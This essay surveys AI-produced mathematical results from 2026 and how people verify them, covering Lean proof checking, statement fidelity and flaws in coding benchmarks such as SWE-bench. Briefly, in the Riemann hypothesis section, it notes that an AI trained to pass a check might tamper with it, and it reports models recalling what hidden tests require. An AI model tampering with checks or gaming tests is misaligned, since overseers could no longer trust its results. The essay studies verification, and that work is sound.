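The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) takes almost no extra work to check. Changing the signs of both x and y leaves xy, u and F₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of F₂ and F₃, which stay zero. At (0, 0, −1/4), u is 1 and every term vanishes except z in F₁.

The determinant takes longer to check. At the origin only the terms z, y and 2x matter, and they give −2. To show that it is −2 everywhere, you differentiate each of the three polynomials with respect to each variable, combine the nine derivatives and check that every non-constant term cancels. Meng and Yang note that a person can do this by hand, and computer algebra software does it almost at once.

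Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that other mathematicians had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, woke up the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, dated 20 July, and mentions that checks in Lean, another proof assistant, appeared the same day. Readers of Alpöge's post only had to do algebra, which would have exposed a wrong map just as quickly, whereas readers of the failed proofs had to find a wrong step somewhere in a long argument.

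The counterexample also settles every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. It doesn't settle dimension two, which Pissolato still lists as open. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, constructs many more, but even the version revised on 4 November has none in two dimensions.

### Infinitely many sets of points

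The unit distance problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős showed how a square grid can give more. In a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into unit distances, which makes about 6n pairs. Using √1,105 instead of 5 gives each such point 32 neighbours, but the grid has to be larger for most points to have all 32.

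This method gives at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, and the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no method does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The best upper bound anyone had proved, from 1984, was a constant times n^(4/3).

Of the three conjectures, this is the one experts most clearly believed. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, nine mathematicians present a disproof and their reactions to it. Noga Alon calls the conjecture the common belief and thinks everyone working in combinatorial geometry had spent time on it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, writes that he thought it quite unlikely to be false and believes most others did too. It had never occurred to him to try to disprove it, partly because it implies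 another conjecture, about how few different distances n points can have, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had since proved. He had taken their proof as a sign that someone would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture as well.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The theorem says that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. In Alon and colleagues' version, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that Will Sawin, one of Alon's co-authors, had soon improved on the model's construction. His exponent is about 1.014. Even with that exponent, the number of points has to grow by a factor of about 10⁷¹ for the number of unit-distance pairs per point to grow tenfold.

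The conjecture is about what happens once n is large enough, so neither a drawing nor a list of a million point sets could have refuted it, since the sets might all be too small. A disproof has to describe infinitely many sets and prove that all of them have enough pairs. The certificate is therefore the proof, and its readers need to know the mathematics it uses.

Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He got more neighbours by using more prime numbers, as in 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 compared with 25 = 5 × 5. The model kept its list of primes fixed and changed the number system. It used number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with roots of polynomials, and let their degree grow without limit. In suitable fields, a single ordinary prime splits into more and more factors as the degree rises. These factors can be combined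 into a great many numbers of size exactly 1, and adding any of those numbers to a point moves it by exactly one unit.

Let f be half the degree of the field. The proof gives constants A and B, with B larger than A, such that the resulting set has at most A^f points and at least B^f / 2 unit distances. If the set has n points, it therefore has at least n^(log B / log A) / 2 unit distances. This exponent is above 1 and stays fixed as f grows, whereas the exponent for Erdős's grid falls toward 1 as the grid grows.

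The hard part is showing that suitable fields exist at arbitrarily high degrees, and the proof relies on a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964 to do this. Victor Wang says the shortened argument takes a few pages for someone with one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory. Gowers writes that he lacks the background in that subject to assess the disproof in detail.

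OpenAI had privately asked several mathematicians to verify the proof. It chose Daniel Litt because he knew the number theory involved, and he says it didn't take him long to convince himself, though he doesn't say how long. He had little experience with the problem itself, and Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never come across it. So several of the people best able to check the disproof had never held the belief it overturned. Gowers had held that belief, but he needed to trust them that the disproof was correct.

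A reader can miss an error in a proof, so the low starting probability matters here in a way it doesn't for Rybin's network. With a starting probability of 1% and a false-accept rate of 10%, as in the earlier table, one favourable verdict would raise the probability only to 9%, but three from readers who don't make the same mistakes would raise it to about 90%. Alon and colleagues also rebuilt the argument in a simpler form, which is a stronger check than reading it. They followed an idea of Sawin's that needs only one ordinary prime where the model had used several, and the theorem no longer depends on the model's own text being free of errors.

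Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four things that a good mathematician would have had to do to find the construction:

- spend significant time on the conjecture;
- seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős had often said that he believed it;
- think it worth a lot of time to extend Erdős's grid to other number fields;
- know enough class field theory, a branch of algebraic number theory, to see that existing results could supply the infinite sequence of fields.

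Sawin explains why even somebody who had reached the third would probably have given up. The natural first step is to pick one number field and let the set of points grow. Every field then gives the same bound as Erdős's original grid, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

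### Why counterexamples are a favourable kind of dissent

If the AI systems had claimed that these conjectures were true, they would have agreed with the experts but given them more to check. A proof of the Jacobian conjecture would have had to cover every polynomial map with a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant, and readers would have had good reason to expect another subtle error.

Expert belief also affects which answer people look for. Bloom thinks most of the human effort on the unit distance problem went into proving the conjecture, which would have left the search for counterexamples relatively neglected. Gowers describes a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and his first hint for this problem is "look for a counterexample". The hint contains one bit of information, but he counts it as worth more because so few people would have taken the idea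 seriously.

Rybin supplied that hint himself, since his first prompt told the model to construct a counterexample. The prompt for the unit distance problem accepted either a proof or a disproof, according to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, so the model had to choose which to attempt. Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that a significant majority of it went into trying to build a counterexample.

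An AI system can also carry out a long, unpromising search more easily than a person can, since a mathematician who spent a year on networks that didn't work would have little to show for it. Gowers spent an evening mistakenly believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He doesn't claim that the model found its counterexample this way, and he expects AI systems to soon solve many problems that will be harder to explain away.

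These successes are little evidence of how often AI is right when it contradicts mathematicians. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI systems to convince people they have a proof than to find a correct one, and thinks mathematicians aren't prepared for this. If a proposed counterexample were a network or a polynomial map, mathematicians could tell within an afternoon that it was false, but several readers might miss the error in a false proof about infinite sequences of number fields.

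### Whether a counterexample teaches anything

Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects that an answer without an explanation is worth little. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he compares the Jacobian result to a tablet from Moses that says only that cancer can be cured. He says Smale listed the problem because solving it was supposed to bring further understanding. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, complains more mildly that one can check the map but would like "to be able to tell a story". Bloom thinks some geometers will be disappointed by how little they learn from the unit distance disproof, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have brought new geometric tools. He still gives "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether the disproof has taught mathematicians something, because it shows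 that number theory is more relevant to such problems than they had suspected.

The objection is fair to the three points and the formula, which do not explain why the conjecture fails. But once people knew that it fails, they knew what to explain, and they quickly found explanations. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits Andy Jiang with a geometric account of the map, which he also found using AI, one day after the announcement. By 23 July, according to Gao, David Speyer had explained it in terms of the tangent lines of a plane curve. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) reaches essentially the same map by extending the simple polynomial x + x²y, so a person could have found it without advanced theory. Meng and Yang used the map to refute the related Hessian conjecture in five or more variables, which leaves only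 its four-variable case open. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) describes new interest in several other conjectures that are equivalent to the Jacobian one.

Rybin's network also led to a theory. Ge and colleagues worked out exactly which orders and splits produce a counterexample on his road map. They then turned this into a recipe that starts from a network with only one route to each customer, where the conjecture can't fail, and adds one shortcut per customer. When they gave the recipe to GPT-5.6 Pro, it found counterexamples starting from 94 differently shaped networks. They suspect that a person with the same recipe could have disproved the conjecture fairly quickly. But before July 2026, a researcher who tried a few starting networks and failed could not have known that a counterexample existed.

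## Machine-checked proofs that people do not yet understand

The mathematicians who checked the unit distance disproof had to read it, and readers sometimes miss errors. A proof assistant lets a computer do the checking, and a computer can check far longer proofs than people can. Between August and November 2026, AI systems produced proofs about several even more famous problems. Some of these proofs are so long that nobody has read them in full, and the mathematicians who accept them do so largely because the proof assistant Lean had already verified them.

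### How Lean checks a proof

This Lean theorem states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement that if two natural numbers a and b are each twice some number, then a + b is too. The last three lines are instructions for building a proof. The first two give the names k and m to the numbers whose doubles are a and b. The third gives k + m as the number whose double is a + b, and uses a program called omega to do the arithmetic.

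Lean turns these instructions into a *proof term*, a longer expression that spells out every step. In Lean's logic, each statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A small program called the *kernel* works out the proof term's type by fixed rules and accepts the theorem only if that type matches the statement. If the last line used k + m + 1 instead, Lean would report an error, because 2(k + m + 1) is not a + b.

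Only the kernel has to be right, because it would reject a faulty proof term whether it came from a bug in omega or from an AI system that had written nonsense. The kernel could have bugs too, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

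### What a successful check leaves to people

A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to judge three things:

- **The statement.** *Statement fidelity* is the degree to which the formal statement matches the question people asked. A theorem that assumed a was both even and odd would pass the check whatever it concluded, because anything follows from a contradiction.
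- **The definitions.** Lean's natural numbers include no negative ones, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them. It will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n.
- **The axioms.** Most Lean proofs need at most three standard ones: the axiom of choice, a rule that statements which imply each other are equal, and a rule for treating related objects as one. An author can add others, or write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. A one-line command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any `sorry`.

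The unit distance conjecture has been disproved in a weaker and a stronger form, so someone who hears only that Lean has accepted a disproof can't tell which one it was. A proof listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, shows that no constant C keeps the number of unit distances below n^(1 + C/log log n). It uses only the three standard axioms. According to its notes, this is the literal negation of Erdős's 1946 conjecture, but it is weaker than OpenAI's result, which gives n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ.

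Running more kernels won't catch a wrongly formalised statement, because they all check the same one. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true before it is checked, true claims always pass, and a false claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing because somebody formalised the wrong statement. A claim that passes is then about 91% likely to be true, and running ten more kernels doesn't change that. If a second person reads the statement independently and finds no fault, and has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of missing one, the probability rises to 99.99%.

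A claim to have a Lean proof is also worth little until other people can run the file. In January 2026, Freeman asked a Lean forum about a supposed Lean proof that the equations of fluid motion are well behaved (*Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, 2026). Another member replied that the promised file hadn't appeared.

The table lists five AI results from the second half of 2026. Only one of them clearly contradicted what most specialists believed.

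| Result | Announced | Expert opinion beforehand | Dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connes's rigidity conjecture is false | 1 August | Probably too broad to be true | Barely |
| Fluid equations can break down under an outside force | 8 September | Open, with a solution expected soon | No |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Mostly believed the hypothesis | Yes |
| Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically | 26 October | Expected | No |
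| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 20 November | Almost nobody doubted it | No |

### Navier–Stokes: a proof in 105 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for deciding whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth. The alternative is a *blow-up*, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them would win the prize. Versions A and B require a proof that smooth flows stay smooth. For C and D, the proof must show that smooth flows can break down, and it may include a smooth outside force that pushes the fluid.

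OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. OpenAI had asked some groups of AI agents to prove A or B and others to prove C or D, so it didn't have to guess the answer in advance. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

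In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed that this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved, and other researchers were already looking for a blow-up, so the AI's result did not contradict the experts.

The outside force is easy to leave out when repeating OpenAI's result, but the theorem doesn't show that a fluid can blow up without one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who found the Jacobian counterexample, claimed that stronger result in a 79-page paper on 20 November. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they hadn't released the numerical data for a key step, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

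Writing a formal proof used to take so long that few people tried. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, asked specialists to check a proof by computer because nobody else knew the area well enough to check it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that this took them half a year. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) quotes a 2005 estimate of 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 person-hours for OpenAI's 166 pages, and he calls the drop to 17 hours revolutionary. The saving is surely large, but the factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time, not the AI's total work.

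People have found the manuscript much harder to use. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans" and that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields Medallist, said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. But the Lean code compiles, so few mathematicians think the result is wrong. On 11 September the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried".

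### The Lean proof and the written proof differ

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that Lean had not checked the 166 pages.

They start with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is false because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a Lean proof that compiled. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was correct, but the argument it had been asked to translate was wrong.

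Something similar happened with Navier–Stokes. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper bounds the derivatives of one function up to order m, using the derivatives of another up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorems need order m + 5, so they prove less than the paper claims. The Lean version of a bound on the effect of the fluid's pressure also contains a quantity that is missing from the written version, and its proof uses a different argument. GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in less than three and a half minutes when the researchers asked it to compare Lemma 8.6 with the Lean code.

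This is probably not fatal, because the kernel checks only the Lean proof. That proof must derive the final theorem from the axioms without relying on the paper, so an error in the paper can't make the theorem false. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

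A mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof matters most to people trying to learn from the paper. When they get stuck on a step, they can't tell whether it is badly explained or wrong, and the Lean check doesn't help if the Lean proof takes another route.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is in general even harder than deciding whether a program halts, because a translator has to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose. But this result is about all possible texts, and authors can still document how one paper relates to its Lean code. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), for example, has an appendix that lists which Lean theorem proves which written one, identifies a lemma that the Lean proof doesn't need, and shows where a formal definition requires 7 instead of 5.

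### Connes's rigidity conjecture

A group is a collection of elements that can be combined, with a way to undo each combination, such as the integers under addition. Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, called its group von Neumann algebra, but different groups sometimes give the same algebra. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that a group with two properties, known as ICC and property (T), never shares its algebra with a different group.

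An algebra can lose information about its group. For example, the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group if you add them with carrying and drop any third digit, and a different group if you add them without carrying. With carrying, 01 + 01 is 10, but without carrying, every element added to itself gives 00. The two groups have the same algebra, because the algebra of a finite group in which the order of addition doesn't matter depends only on the number of elements.

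On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample that uses carrying in much larger, infinite groups. The groups have the same algebras, but they differ because one contains elements that return to the identity after exactly four steps and another doesn't. J. L. Nielsen has disputed the counterexample.

*ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a second counterexample to the conjecture, which Zhou found with GPT-5.6 Sol and had drafted by 27 July. OpenAI keeps one part of the group fixed and changes the commutative part, whereas Zhou keeps both parts and changes how one acts on the other. Even if there is an error in OpenAI's groups, Zhou's still disprove the conjecture if they are correct. Zhou also states that OpenAI's groups have both required properties, and MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, treats OpenAI's counterexample as valid. Neither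 is a line-by-line check, but together with Zhou's construction they make it likely that the conjecture is false, whether or not Nielsen's objection is correct.

Lean has checked less here than for Navier–Stokes. Zhou used it to check selected parts of his argument. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalised mathematics, lists a conditional formalisation of his counterexample, meaning that the Lean proof assumes some results. Readers have to check that those results are true.

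Zhou writes that mathematicians already considered the original conjecture too broad. They had moved on to a narrower version about groups called higher-rank lattices. These counterexamples don't refute that version. So although the AI systems contradicted a famous conjecture, they probably didn't contradict most of the experts.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The clearest case of dissent is about how long computers need to solve hard problems. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list, where each rule involves at most three switches. One rule might require switch 1 to be on or switch 2 to be off. Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which says that, for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(δn)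 steps in the worst case. Hundreds of papers use it to show that other problems have no fast solution.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that breaks this limit, and Anthropic announced a disproof too. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules:

1. The rules are "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. If the rules shared no switch, one could count the settings for each rule separately and multiply.
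2. The algorithm replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The formula that counts valid settings then gives 5 − 2T.
3. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3. The count splits into 3 settings for switches 1 and 2, times 1 for switch 3, which makes 3.
4. The slope of the line is −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the right answer.

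With more switches, the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm needs the curve's value and rates of change at several points. The hard part of the proof is showing that these can be computed quickly enough. OpenAI claims a running time of 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n / √(log n). For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than δn for any fixed positive δ.

We can't check this algorithm by running it. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for problems with a limited number of rules per switch. The proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. No computer could store such a problem, so the certificate has to be the proof, as with the unit distance problem.

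Lean has accepted a version of that proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the formal bound is slightly weaker than the paper's but still refutes ETH. A Lean function has no running time of its own, so a formal statement about speed has to define what an algorithm is and what counts as a step. Somebody has to confirm that these definitions match the ones computer scientists use.

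Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Dias and Lima describe the claim as under review but assume the proofs are correct. In November, theorists still described the claim differently. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the two companies "claim to refute" ETH, while *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats ETH as false. The machine check and the second disproof make it likely that ETH is false, but a verdict from the reviewers would be stronger evidence that the formal statement is right than either company's word.

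The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Williams had long been sceptical of the hypothesis and felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised. Impagliazzo said he would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain how they thought of it.

The result also changes less than the first headlines suggested. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, but Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old results survive in a slightly weaker form under a hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99), and the new algorithms aren't fast enough to contradict it. For example, ETH ruled out anything substantially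 faster than 2^(√n) for some problems on planar graphs, and the older hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49).

### Yang–Mills

Yang–Mills theory is the basis of physicists' description of three of the four fundamental forces. Its Millennium problem has two parts: to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics, and that it has a "mass gap", which would mean that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part on 26 October but didn't release it, asking five physicists to assess it first.

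On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that the members had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They had concentrated on this check, which people have to do themselves. It was a substantial task because the formal statement has to define what it means for a quantum theory to exist. The committee published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which the members said they "do not claim to fully understand".

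The answer surprised nobody. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, said Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s had met no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. Their positions determine how far the number of primes up to a given size differs from the standard estimate. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2.

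On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. The proof is far too long for anyone to read, so the first thing to check was whether it proved the right statement.

That part is short. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already defined the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then s has real part 1/2, unless s is a negative even integer or 1. The exception for 1 is there because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, while in ordinary mathematics the zeta function has no value at 1.

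The next day, two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib announced that they had checked the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They used several checkers written in different languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The organisations also ran the checks on an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. This matters when an AI system has written the files, because a system trained to pass a check may find a way to tamper with it.

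Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own checks of the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he found the proof used only the three standard axioms. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) says he confirmed that the theorem was about Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. One checker took about 28 minutes and another just over three, while Alpöge and Claude had worked on the proof for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

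A later Hindustan Times article said that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement matched the actual problem. This contradicts the joint announcement of 21 November, which certified both the statement and the proof. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards the prize. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute hadn't decided whether to award it, and quoted its president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

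### Whether to accept a proof nobody has read

The main argument for accepting these proofs is that computers check logic better than people. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who leads a large Lean project, said the computer is "way pickier than I am". Maynard put the probability that the Riemann proof is correct at 98 or 99%. A conventional proof of comparable length would deserve much less confidence, because each reader would see only a small part of it and could miss errors where the parts meet.

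Others object to treating a successful check as enough. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Kevin Buzzard, a leading user of Lean, told a meeting at the Royal Society that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. Maynard was nearly certain that the Riemann proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

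Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago agrees that understanding is the goal, but he defends Alpöge, comparing him to someone who has found the right volume in a library of every possible book and doesn't claim to have written it. Calegari thinks that having a proof and understanding it have become separate, and that mathematicians can now start working on understanding this one.

These objections are mostly about what a proof is for, and they give little reason to doubt the theorems. Knowing that ETH is false is enough for someone who wants to stop relying on it, but anyone who wants a practical algorithm needs the ideas behind the disproof. It seems reasonable to accept a theorem as true before anyone understands its proof, provided that independent specialists have read the formal statement and its definitions.

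That condition matters most when the AI system disagrees with the experts. If the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis had been wrong, mathematicians would have kept believing something they already had good reason to believe. But a faulty definition of an algorithm in the disproof of ETH could lead theorists to give up a correct belief.

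## Cheap checks that can be wrong: software tests, measurements and AI judges

A proof assistant almost never accepts a faulty proof, but most quick checks outside mathematics pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. The *false-reject rate* is the share of right answers that fail a check. It matters when an AI contradicts experts, because experts who already doubt a claim will readily take a failed check as proof that they were right.

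### Wei's verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard tasks are to do with how hard they are to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Engineers need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but any user can quickly see whether the site works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Wei also notes that some claims take far longer to check than to make, such as the advice to eat only bison and broccoli, which would take years to test.

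People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Once a teacher has written an answer key, they can mark any number of exams quickly. A good set of software tests does the same for programs.

Wei's "verifier's law" says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
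- It is possible to check many solutions at once.
- The check follows the real quality of a solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions, so that a slightly better one gets a slightly higher score.

These conditions help because a model learns from many small corrections, each of which needs a score. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size, one of the problems that Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by repeatedly guessing solutions and scoring them.

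Factoring a large number meets the first four conditions but not the fifth. A number close to a factor is no better than any other wrong answer, so a system searching for factors can't tell whether it is getting closer. Wei's broader claim is that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, but this doesn't tell us which tasks are solvable.

His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that researchers have proposed. But as he notes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. The evidence therefore includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law is probably right in direction, since a model can't learn much from scores it doesn't get, but it doesn't help people decide whether to believe a particular answer.

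A dissenting claim can meet the first condition. Mathematicians agreed on what a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would look like, even though many expected there wasn't one. The fourth condition is more of a problem. For example, someone who opens a website can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

### Software tests

A software test runs a program on some input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a program that identifies leap years is tested on 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes all three tests, but it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. Tests can also fail a correct program, for example by calling one of its functions by a name the programmer couldn't have known.

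SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from public software projects, has had both faults. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, then changes the code. The change counts as a solution if it passes tests that the model can't see.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

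- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so correct solutions without a function of that name fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had left out. One description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

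The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It also isn't a false-reject rate, because a faulty test may reject only some correct solutions.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks, while AI agents under human supervision counted 200. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of all tasks, so they must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the total. Some tests were too weak to detect an incomplete solution, which the human reviewers considered the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. Models may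 also remember what a test requires. When GPT-5.2 solved a nearly impossible problem in the older benchmark, its reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced the setting the tests needed.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a test that requires a wrong answer. A function should return "true" if a value is not on a list. The test gives it the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4], but requires "false". The project's original programmers had made this mistake and later corrected it, but the benchmark kept the old test, so a model that writes the function correctly will fail.

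Tests reflect what the people who wrote them believed a program should do, so if those people were mistaken, the tests can reject a correct program. Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for a system. A computer can run the tests without error, but somebody has to decide what to test and which answers to expect.

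The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, studied false accepts in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide what goes into the projects' code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from three projects. The maintainers were inconsistent, accepting only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Even after METR adjusted for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

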